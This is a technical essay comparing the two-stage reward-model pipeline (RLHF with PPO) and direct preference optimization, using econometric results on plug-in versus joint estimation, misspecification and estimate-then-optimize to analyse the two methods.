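# Two-stage versus end-to-end estimation in learning policies from human preferences

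## Learning a policy from human comparisons, with and without a reward model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which makes it fluent and knowledgeable but not especially helpful. Developers therefore usually add a later stage of training, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The two main methods for this stage can use the same set of comparisons. In the older method, the reward-model pipeline, developers fit a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Most of the literature calls this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

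Econometricians have long studied a similar choice. They can estimate an intermediate quantity first and treat the estimate as the truth in a second calculation, or estimate everything at once. Whether their results apply to language models depends on what each method maximises and over which set of models.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A *prompt* $x$ is the text a user supplies, and a *response* $y$ is the full text the model returns. A *policy* $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, usually after supervised training on human-written answers. *Comparison data* are triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, the response a person preferred, and the response that person rejected. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi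 and Sun (2026) describe this in statistical terms, with the prompt as a covariate, the response as a structured output, and the label as a noisy outcome that reflects a latent utility. In one of their examples, the prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second response.

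Comparisons are popular partly because people are bad at giving scores. In early experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Labellers often rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Pairs from one ranking are highly correlated, so the number of pairs overstates the amount of independent evidence in a dataset. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

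Both methods need a rule that connects comparisons to some underlying measure of quality. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the chance of preferring one response to another at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one response's reward is higher than another's by 1, the probability that a person prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The probability is 0.5 for a gap of 0 and about 0.88 for a gap of 2.

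The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding the same constant to every response's reward for a given prompt changes no probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward. They do determine its scale, because a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of choosing the better response, so the noise in people's choices sets the unit of reward. This probability differs from the rate at which labellers agree, which was 72.6% among Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers. If every pair had the same gap, and each labeller independently chose the better response with probability $p$, two labellers would agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 72.6% then corresponds to $p \approx 0.84$, or a gap of about 1.6.

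Both methods estimate rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed comparisons most probable. Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 73 prefer B. The log-likelihood of a reward gap $g$ in favour of B is $73 \log \sigma(g) + 27 \log \sigma(-g)$. It peaks where $\sigma(g) = 0.73$, so the estimated gap is $g = \log(73/27) \approx 0.99$.

### The reward-model pipeline

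The first stage does this calculation on a large scale. An *explicit reward model* $r_\phi(x,y)$ is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that produces a single number. They then choose its parameters $\phi$ to minimise the average negative log-likelihood over the comparison data $\mathcal{D}$:

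$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

If only the last layer is trained, this is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues note.

In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

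The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they separate. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL. Ziegler and colleagues argued that the penalty preserves variety in the output and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style tasks it also helped define the task, since people judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

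In the earlier example with two responses, the reward model scores B exactly 1 higher than A. If the reference policy produces A 80% of the time and B 20%, the best policy produces B about 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 65% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.98% with $\beta = 0.1$. These probabilities depend on the reward gap, the reference policy and $\beta$ together, so they need not match the share of people who prefer B, which is 73% here.

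Real text has too many possible responses to list, so developers search for the best policy by sampling. They usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which draws responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored better than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the algorithm's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a small factor in one update.

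The two stages can use models of different sizes. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with up to 175 billion parameters against reward models with 6 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training larger reward models could be unstable. The reward model and the policy can therefore differ in what they are able to represent.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same second-stage objective and showed how to reach its solution without fitting a reward model first. The derivation is short. For one prompt and any reward function $r$, define

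$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Write $\rho_{\pi}(x,y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which a policy $\pi$ multiplies the reference policy's probability for a response. Taking logarithms and rearranging then turns the definition into an expression for the reward:

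$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Now put this expression in place of $r$ in the objective. The terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\rho_{\pi}(x,y)\big] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

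That last step, and so the method, depends on $\pi^*$ being among the available policies, because otherwise the maximum cannot lie at $\pi^*$. According to the paper's appendix, the derivation holds for "a general non-parametric policy class", one that can represent any distribution over responses. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, describe the original setting as tabular, meaning that every prompt–response pair has its own free parameter. A real network shares its parameters across prompts and responses, so it may be unable to represent $\pi^*$, and then the two methods can arrive at different policies even with unlimited data.

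Granting the assumption, the rest is substitution. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it drops out:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - \beta\log\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big).$$

This cancellation is what makes the method practical, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody could compute it. The formula now gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the optimal policy alone. Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and applying maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, again an average over the comparison data:

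$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\{\log\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \log\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\}\big)\Big].$$

It has the same form as the reward-model loss $\mathcal{L}_R$, with $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ in place of the explicit score. This quantity is the *implicit reward*. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the policy that produces B about 40% of the time has implicit rewards of $\log(0.405/0.2) \approx 0.70$ for B and $\log(0.595/0.8) \approx -0.30$ for A. The gap is 1, the same as between the original scores of 1 and 0. Both implicit rewards are lower than the original scores by $\log Z(x) \approx 0.30$, a shift that doesn't matter because comparisons cannot determine the levels.

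Rafailov and colleagues proved that the change of variables loses no generality. Among all the reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward. The proof requires a positive $\beta$ and a reference policy that gives every response a positive probability. Like the derivation, it also requires that the policy be unrestricted.

Training with this loss is ordinary supervised learning. Each comparison raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every comparison has weight one half. The weight falls to about 0.05 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to about 0.95 when it is 3 lower.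 The policy does not have to generate text during training. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count two models in memory for DPO and four for the usual pipeline with PPO.

DPO still depends on one preliminary estimate, the reference policy. When the model that generated the comparison data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fit a reference policy to the preferred responses by maximum likelihood and then run DPO with it.

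### Stages, samples and optimisers

In its original form, DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, while PPO learns from responses that the current policy has just produced. PPO's approach is called *on-policy sampling*, and it does not depend on having a reward model. In *online DPO*, for example, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a judge picks the better of each pair, and the policy takes a step on the DPO loss. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, did this at every training step with a large language model as the judge. Other versions use a reward model as the judge, and many of these also work in larger rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes methods that repeatedly generate and label a new batch from the updated model.

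Three features therefore vary separately: whether there is a fitted reward model, where the training responses come from, and which algorithm updates the policy.

| Method | Fitted reward model | Source of responses | Policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model pipeline with PPO | Yes | Current policy | PPO |
| DPO | No | Fixed dataset | DPO loss |
| Online DPO, reward model as judge | Yes | Current policy | DPO loss |
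| Online DPO, prompted language model as judge | No | Current policy | DPO loss |
| Best-of-N | Yes | Reference policy, at time of use | None |

Best-of-N, which Rafailov and colleagues used as a baseline, draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. It uses no reinforcement learning.

The third row is the most likely to mislead. If the judge is a reward model that developers fitted to the original human comparisons, online DPO is a two-stage method, despite its name. It shares the pipeline's first stage and replaces PPO with the DPO loss in the second. Comparing it with PPO therefore tests the optimisers, while comparing it with ordinary DPO both changes the source of the responses and adds a reward model. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a well-known experiment with this second structure, reported in *Understanding the performance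 gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used one loss throughout, a squared-error relative of DPO called IPO, and varied whether the responses came from a fixed dataset or from the current policy. However, a preference model trained on the same comparisons labelled the fresh responses.

Online DPO also differs slightly in its optimisation, because the policy's parameters both appear in the loss and affect which responses are sampled. In ordinary DPO they appear only in the loss, and in the pipeline's second stage they affect only the sampling. Guo and colleagues ignore the effect on sampling when they compute the gradient, and treat each newly labelled pair as fixed data.

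"Online" can also mean that people keep labelling while the policy trains, and this meaning matters more for estimation. Ziegler and colleagues tried this within the two-stage pipeline, collecting human judgments on the current policy's responses and refitting the reward model 19 times during training. New human labels add information about what people want, but a reward model's scores on new responses do not, because everything it has learned about preferences came from the original comparisons and the network it was initialized from. Guo and colleagues' judge falls between these cases. It was a much larger model than the policy and had knowledge that the human comparisons did not contain, so the advantage they report for online DPO over ordinary DPO reflects a different source of labels as well as fresher responses.

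## What econometrics says about two-step and joint estimation

Economists often need a quantity that nobody recorded, such as the inflation rate that workers expected when they agreed their wages. A *two-step estimator* estimates the missing quantity from other data, then uses that estimate in the main analysis. It is also a *plug-in estimator* if the second step treats the estimate as the true value. A *joint estimator* instead estimates all the unknown parameters together, usually by maximising a single likelihood for all the data.

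### How first-step error reaches the second step

Plug-in estimates look more precise than they are if a researcher calculates their standard errors as if the first step were exact. *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models* (Murphy and Topel, 1985) showed that the resulting hypothesis tests are wrong even in large samples. More data does not help because the errors from both steps shrink at the same rate, so the neglected error stays the same share of the total. The paper's correction also works when joint estimation takes too much computation, and it had a major effect on the tests in two examples from the literature.

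Newey and McFadden (1994), in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, gave a general formula. Let $\gamma$ be the first-step parameter, $\theta$ the parameter of interest and $z$ one observation. The first step chooses $\hat\gamma$ to make the sample average of some function $m(z,\gamma)$ equal zero. The second step chooses $\hat\theta$ to make the average of another function $g(z,\theta,\hat\gamma)$ equal zero. Most common estimators have this form. In maximum likelihood, for example, the function is the derivative of the log-likelihood. When $\theta$ and $\gamma$ are single numbers, the variance of $\hat\theta$ in a large sample is $V/n$, where

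$$V = \frac{1}{G_\theta^2}\Big\{\mathbb{E}[g^2] + G_\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\psi^2] + 2\,G_\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g\psi]\Big\}.$$

- $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$ is the second step's own noise, which would remain if $\gamma$ were known.
- $\psi(z)$ is the contribution of one observation to the error in $\hat\gamma$, so $\mathbb{E}[\psi^2]$ is the variance of the first-step estimate, before dividing by $n$.
- $G_\gamma$ is the derivative of the average of $g$ with respect to $\gamma$. It measures how far a first-step error moves the second-step equation.
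- $\mathbb{E}[g\psi]$ is the covariance between the two sources of noise, which matters when both steps use the same observations.
- $G_\theta$ is the derivative of the average of $g$ with respect to $\theta$. It converts errors in the equation into errors in $\hat\theta$.

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate average household spending minus the cost of travelling to the shops. A survey records each household's spending and distance to the shops, and a separate, equally large sample of tickets gives an estimated price per mile. The average distance is 2 miles, the variance of net spending is 1, and the variance of the price estimate is 0.5, both before dividing by $n$. Here $G_\theta = -1$ and $G_\gamma = -2$, and the covariance is zero because the samples are independent. The correct variance is therefore $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$. Treating the price as exact would give a variance of 1 and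 a standard error too small by a factor of about 1.7.

Newey and McFadden proved that, under regularity conditions, first-step error affects the second step's variance only if a wrong value of $\gamma$ would also make $\hat\theta$ converge to the wrong value as the data grow. In weighted least squares, it would not. The researcher first estimates how noisy each observation is, then gives noisier observations less weight in a regression. Wrong weights make the estimate less precise but leave it centred on the true value, so $G_\gamma = 0$ and small errors in the weights have no first-order effect. Econometricians call an estimator with this property orthogonal to its first step.

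Heckman's method for studying wages, which Newey and McFadden use as an example, usually lacks this property. Only people who work have wages, and they may differ from everyone else. The first step therefore fits a model of who works. The second step regresses workers' wages on their characteristics plus a correction term calculated from the first model. An error in the first model makes the correction term wrong, which distorts the wage equation unless the term's true coefficient is zero. In that case the term is irrelevant to wages, so errors in it do no harm.

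The covariance term can also be negative, and the correct variance can then be lower than the one that ignores the first step. Newey and McFadden describe a condition that guarantees this, but the cases that satisfy it are "somewhat rare".

### Why joint estimation is efficient, and fragile

Newey and McFadden showed that if the whole model is right, maximum likelihood for all the parameters together has the smallest large-sample variance among estimators that set an average of the kind above to zero. Two-step estimators belong to this class, since their two equations can be stacked into one system.

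The argument is short for a single parameter. Let $s$ be the derivative of the log-likelihood at the true value, and let $m$ be the function that defines some rival estimator. For the rival to be consistent, the average of $m$ must be zero at the true parameter, whatever the true parameter is. Differentiating that condition gives $\mathbb{E}[\partial m/\partial\theta] = -\mathbb{E}[ms]$. The rival's variance is therefore

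$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[m^2]}{\mathbb{E}[ms]^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]},$$

where the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz and the right-hand side is the variance of maximum likelihood. In large samples, any rival in the class equals the maximum likelihood estimate plus some uncorrelated noise.

A joint estimator gains precision by using each equation to improve the estimates from the others, but this also means that a mistake in one equation can bias the others. Suppose $x$ is a noisy measurement of an unknown number $a$, and $y$ is a noisy measurement of a number $b$ that theory sets at zero. Both have variance 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. If the average of $y$ over $n$ observations is 0.1, the average of $x$ is probably about 0.08 too high as well. The joint estimate of $a$ is therefore $\bar x - 0.8\,\bar y$, with variance $0.36/n$, whereas $\bar x$ alone has variance $1/n$.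 But if the theory is wrong and $b$ is really 0.5, the joint estimate converges to $a - 0.4$, even though the model of $x$ is correct and $\bar x$ alone converges to $a$.

*Specification Tests in Econometrics* (Hausman, 1976) describes the same problem in models of a whole economy. These models contain several equations, such as one for consumption and one for investment, whose variables influence one another. Two-stage least squares estimates each equation separately. Three-stage least squares estimates them together, using the correlations between their errors, and is efficient when every equation is right. If one equation is wrong, two-stage least squares is inconsistent for that equation only, whereas three-stage least squares is generally inconsistent for all of them. The inconsistency in a correct equation depends on how strongly the estimated correlations link it to the wrong one.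 If the errors are uncorrelated across equations, the two methods coincide, and only the wrong equation is estimated inconsistently.

The two methods compared here differ in how much of the model they rely on, and both work in stages despite their names. Econometricians call this the difference between *limited-information* and *full-information* estimators. Newey and McFadden note that limited-information methods are easier to compute and relatively insensitive to misspecification.

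### Disagreement as a test

If a cautious estimator and an efficient one should agree when the model is right, a large disagreement is evidence against the model. To judge what counts as large, one needs the variance of the difference, and this looks awkward because both estimates come from the same data. The version that Hausman published in 1978 is built on a simple answer. Call the efficient estimate $\hat\theta_0$ and the cautious one $\hat\theta_1$. If the model is right, $\hat\theta_0$ must be uncorrelated with the difference $\hat\theta_1 - \hat\theta_0$. Otherwise a researcher could reduce its variance by adding some multiple of the difference, and it would not have been efficient. The variance of the difference is then just the difference of the variances, and the test statistic for a single parameter is

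$$H = \frac{(\hat\theta_1 - \hat\theta_0)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_1) - \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_0)}.$$

When the model is right, $H$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

In the example with $x$ and $y$, the two estimates differ by exactly $0.8\,\bar y$, so the test amounts to checking whether $b$ is zero. With 100 observations, the estimates have variances of 0.01 and 0.0036, so their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01 - 0.0036} = 0.08$. If $b$ is 0.5, the estimates should differ by about 0.4, or five standard deviations.

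Hausman's working paper applied the idea to the wages of 629 male high-school graduates over six years. The efficient estimator assumed that a man's permanent unrecorded traits, such as "spunk", were unrelated to his recorded circumstances. The cautious estimator gave each man his own constant and used only changes over time. The estimates differed widely. For example, living in a rural area went with wages about 12% lower by the efficient method and 1% lower by the cautious one, a gap of nearly five standard errors. The test statistic for all ten coefficients was 12.99, against a 1% critical value of 2.32, so Hausman rejected the efficient estimator's assumption. This also cast doubt on many earlier wage studies, which had to make the same assumption because they had data for only one year.

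A failure to reject is harder to interpret. Hausman also compared two-stage and three-stage least squares on Klein's Model I, a small model of the American economy between the wars. The test did not reject the model, since the statistic was 12.71 and its expected value for a correct model is 12. But other tests had already rejected some of the model's restrictions, and Hausman's estimates were too imprecise for his test to have much power. The test also cannot detect a fault that shifts both estimators by the same amount. A rejection shows only that something in the model is wrong and does not identify the fault.

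### Where a wrong model converges

Maximum likelihood settles somewhere even when no parameter value is correct. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied this limit, the *pseudo-true value*. If the data come from a distribution $p$ and the model's distributions are $f_\theta$, it is

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_p[\log f_\theta(z)] = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,f_\theta).$$

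The two forms are equivalent because the KL divergence equals $\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(z)] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log f_\theta(z)]$, and the first term does not depend on $\theta$. The average is over the true distribution, so the fit is best where data are plentiful.

Suppose a model assumes that two coins have the same probability of heads, but one lands heads 90% of the time and the other 50%. If each coin accounts for half the tosses, the estimate of that shared probability converges to 0.7. If the first coin accounts for 90% of the tosses, it converges to 0.86. The mix of data changes the value the estimate converges to because the model is misspecified; with a correct model, it would affect only how quickly the estimate approaches the truth.

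The pseudo-true value may still be the number the researcher wants. For instance, fitting a normal distribution with the wrong fixed variance gives the right mean. But White showed that the usual tests are invalid under misspecification, and provided replacements. The usual tests use a standard variance formula that relies on an identity between the slope and the variance of the score $s$, and that identity generally fails when the model is wrong.

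One protection is to model only outcomes given the circumstances. Vuong, in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, emphasised that such a model is unaffected by mistakes about how the circumstances are distributed. For example, a wage equation can be estimated without modelling how many people live in the countryside. But if the wage equation itself is misspecified, the share of rural workers in the sample still affects what its estimates converge to, as the share of tosses did for the coins.

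### Imposing a restriction during the fit or afterwards

A researcher who believes that parameters satisfy some restriction can impose it while fitting, or fit without it and then *project*, which means replacing the unrestricted estimate with the nearest value that satisfies the restriction. Whether the two methods give the same estimate depends on how distance is measured.

Suppose two independent estimates have variances of 1 and 4, and the restriction is that both have the same true value. With normal errors, maximum likelihood under this restriction weights each estimate in proportion to the inverse of its variance, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate has a variance of $0.8^2 \times 1 + 0.2^2 \times 4 = 0.8$. If the researcher instead starts from the two unrestricted estimates and picks the number that minimizes the sum of squared distances to them, the result is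 their simple average. Its variance is $(1+4)/4 = 1.25$, which is higher than the variance of 1 from using the first estimate alone.

The second route loses precision because of the distance it minimises, not because it has two steps. In general, projection minimises $(\hat\pi - \pi(\theta))'\,W\,(\hat\pi - \pi(\theta))$, where $\hat\pi$ is the vector of free estimates, $\pi(\theta)$ is the vector of values that the restriction allows, and $W$ is a weighting matrix. Newey and McFadden showed that $W = \Omega^{-1}$ gives the smallest variance, where $\Omega$ is the variance matrix of the free estimates. In this example, that choice reproduces the restricted fit exactly.

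If the restriction is false, the two methods converge to different values. Suppose the true value is 0 for the precisely measured quantity and 1 for the noisy one. The restricted fit converges to 0.2 and the simple average to 0.5, though no single number can match both true values. The restricted fit gives more weight to the quantity that is easier to measure, which need not be the more important one. If errors in both quantities matter equally, 0.5 is better, with a total squared error of 0.50 against 0.68, but if errors in the precisely measured quantity matter four times as much, 0.2 is better.

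Which estimator is better also depends on sample size. Suppose each estimate is an average of $n$ readings, so the variances are $1/n$ and $4/n$, and the true values differ by $\delta$. If errors in both quantities matter equally, the expected total squared error is $0.68\,\delta^2 + 1.6/n$ for the restricted fit and $0.5\,\delta^2 + 2.5/n$ for the simple average. These are equal at $n = 5/\delta^2$. With a gap of 1, the simple average is better beyond five readings. With a gap of 0.1, it is better only beyond 500, and with fewer readings the restricted fit is better even though its restriction is false.

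### A shortcut for models of planning

Economists studying people who plan ahead have made this choice for computational reasons. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) examined how Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. A worn engine costs more to run, but replacing it now brings forward a large expense. The best choice each month depends on all the later ones, so calculating the probability of replacement at a given mileage requires solving a dynamic programming problem.

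Rust's method, the *nested fixed point* algorithm, has two loops. The inner loop takes a trial set of costs, solves the planning problem completely, and calculates how likely Zurcher's choices would have been under those costs. The outer loop adjusts the costs to raise that likelihood, and the inner loop runs again after each adjustment. This produces a maximum likelihood estimate with the planning model imposed throughout, but solving the problem so many times is slow.

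Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoid most of this work. Zurcher had already solved the planning problem, and his solution can be inferred from how often he replaced engines at each mileage. If the unobserved influences on his choices follow the usual logistic form, a replacement rate of 10% means that replacing was worth $\log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$ relative to waiting. DPO's derivation recovers reward gaps from a policy's probabilities in much the same way. The first step estimates the replacement rates directly from the data. The second uses those rates to predict Zurcher's future choices and finds the costs that best explain the choices he made. This avoids solving the planning problem, but the estimated rates are noisy at mileages that few buses reached.

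Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002), in *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm*, connected the two methods. They took the costs estimated in the second step and used the replacement rates those costs imply as a new first step. Repeating this until the estimates stop changing gives the maximum likelihood estimate. They also proved that stopping early does not change the large-sample variance. Around the optimal plan, a small mistake about future choices has almost no effect on the plan's value, so first-step error has no first-order effect on the second step, which is the $G_\gamma = 0$ case again.

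In samples of realistic size, a second round substantially improved precision over the Hotz–Miller estimate in all of their experiments, while continuing to full maximum likelihood added little. These estimators are all equal in large-sample theory, so the theory can miss differences that matter in practice.

### Estimating in order to decide

So far the goal has been an accurate parameter. Often the parameter is only a means to a decision, and the decision's cost is what matters. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared three ways of using data to choose a decision $w$ whose cost $c(w,z)$ depends on an uncertain outcome $z$:

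- *Estimate-then-optimize* fits a model of $z$ by maximum likelihood and chooses the decision that would be best if the fitted model were true.
- *Integrated estimation and optimization* also uses the model, but picks the parameter $\theta$ whose recommended decision $w_\theta$ would have cost least on the data.
- *Sample average approximation* does without a model of $z$ and picks the decision that would have cost least on the data.

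They measured performance by regret, the expected cost of the chosen decision minus that of the best one. If the model is right, the regret of all three methods shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Estimate-then-optimize has the smallest regret, followed by the integrated method and then sample averaging. This ranking is one of *stochastic dominance*, so it applies to the chance of a large regret as well as to the average. In the limiting distribution, estimate-then-optimize is no more likely than either other method to exceed any given level of regret.

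The reason is the efficiency of maximum likelihood. The cost curve is flat near the best decision, so regret is approximately $\tfrac12 H(\hat\theta - \theta_0)^2$, where $\theta_0$ is the true parameter and $H$ is the curvature of the cost. The estimator with the smallest variance therefore has the smallest regret. The second stage adds no sampling error because the best decision is a fixed function of $\theta$, so this two-stage method is fully efficient even though its estimation stage does not use the cost.

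If the model is wrong, regret no longer goes to zero for the two methods that use it. Estimate-then-optimize converges to the decision that is optimal under the pseudo-true parameter value. The integrated method converges to the best of all the decisions that are optimal under some parameter value. These include the estimate-then-optimize decision, so the integrated method's limiting regret is no higher, and it is the same if the two decisions are equally good. Sample averaging doesn't use the model, so its regret still goes to zero.

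These results assume that each method has a unique solution with unlimited data, that the costs and the model are smooth, and that the optimisation is nearly exact, with an error that shrinks faster than $1/n$. The ranking under a correct model also requires that the model have no more parameters than the decision has dimensions. Otherwise, many parameter values could lead to the same decision, and the integrated method could not distinguish between them. The integrated method and sample averaging also need a cost that one can calculate for any decision on each past observation.

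The newsvendor problem, a stock-ordering problem, meets that last requirement. A seller orders five products before knowing the demand. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 5. Demand for product $j$ is normal with mean $3j$ and standard deviation 1. The model sets the mean to $j\theta$, so the seller only has to estimate $\theta$, whose true value is 3. The best order exceeds mean demand by about 0.97 standard deviations. In the misspecified version, the model assumes standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the five products.

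Elmachtoub and colleagues simulated both versions with 10 to 50 observations. At every sample size, estimate-then-optimize did best and sample averaging worst with the correct model, and the order reversed with the misspecified one. The set-up is simple enough to calculate what the theory implies for large samples:

| | Estimate-then-optimize | Integrated | Sample averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model: average regret | $0.75/n$ | $1.67/n$ | $8.3/n$ |
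| Misspecified model: limiting regret | 7.6 | 6.8 | 0 |

The lowest achievable expected cost is about 7.5, and both methods that use the misspecified model have roughly twice that cost. Estimate-then-optimize still finds $\theta = 3$, because the wrong standard deviations do not affect the estimated mean. It then adds too much safety stock, ordering about 7.8 units of the first product when 4.0 would be best. The integrated method converges to $\theta \approx 2.85$, which is a worse estimate of demand but offsets some of the excess stock. The improvement is modest because adjusting a single parameter cannot correct all five errors in the model.

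In another experiment, the researchers varied the assumed standard deviations from correct to badly wrong. Estimate-then-optimize remained best while the model was nearly right, and the ranking gradually reversed as the error grew.

The comparison between the two model-based methods also holds when the best decision varies with circumstances, such as the season or the customer. Sample averaging is harder to extend to this case because, with no restriction on how decisions may vary, it would pick whatever would have been best for each past case and offer no guidance for a new one. To use it, someone has to choose a limited class of decision rules, which may not include the best rule.

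## Which estimators the two methods are, and what that predicts

In both methods the decision is a policy, and its regret is the value it gives up relative to the best policy. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent, and $\Pi$ the set of policies that the language model can represent. The value of a policy under a reward function $r$ is the objective of the pipeline's second stage, averaged over prompts:

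$$J(\pi; r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\ell(r)$ the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of the comparisons under rewards $r$, and $\hat r_\pi = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the implicit reward of a policy $\pi$.

### Three objectives

| Method | What it maximises |
|---|---|
| Reward-model pipeline | $\ell(r)$ over $r \in \mathcal{R}$, giving $\hat r$; then $J(\pi;\hat r)$ over $\pi \in \Pi$ |
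| DPO | $\ell(\hat r_\pi)$ over $\pi \in \Pi$ |
| Value maximisation | $\hat J(\pi)$, an estimate of $J(\pi; r^*)$ from the data, over $\pi \in \Pi$ |

Integrated estimation and optimization would mean value maximisation here. DPO also fits the policy in one step, but it chooses the policy that best explains the comparisons, and its objective does not include the policy's expected reward.

In the terms of Elmachtoub and colleagues, DPO is estimate-then-optimize with the optimisation already done. If DPO returns the policy $\hat\pi$, its estimate of the reward is $\hat r_{\hat\pi}$. The value of any other policy under that estimate is

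$$J(\pi;\hat r_{\hat\pi}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

which is highest at $\pi = \hat\pi$. Shi and colleagues use this fact to put both methods in one form: each returns the best available policy for its own maximum likelihood estimate of the reward. The methods differ in the set of reward functions they search. The pipeline searches $\mathcal{R}$, and DPO searches the implicit rewards of the policies in $\Pi$. The result that integrated methods have lower limiting regret under misspecification therefore gives no reason to prefer DPO.

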